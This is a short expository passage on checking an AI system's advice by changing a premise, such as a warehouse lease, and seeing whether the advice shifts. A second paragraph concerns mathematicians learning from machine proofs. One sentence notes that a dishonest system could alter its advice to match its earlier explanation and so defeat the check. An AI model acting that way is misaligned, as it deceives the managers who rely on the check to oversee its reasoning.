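A one-off plan allows an easier check that needs only the system's answer, not the outcome. If the system says that the warehouse should close because its lease is ending, the managers can tell it that the landlord has offered ten more years and see whether its advice changes. This is the same idea as moving the pawn that could chase a knight away. The check is less reliable with a dishonest system, which could change its advice to match its earlier explanation.

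In mathematics, how people use the new proofs will show whether they have learned from them. Number theorists will have learned something from Alpöge's proof if they use its ideas to solve problems that no machine has solved. Only citing the theorem would be like looking up a move in an endgame table.
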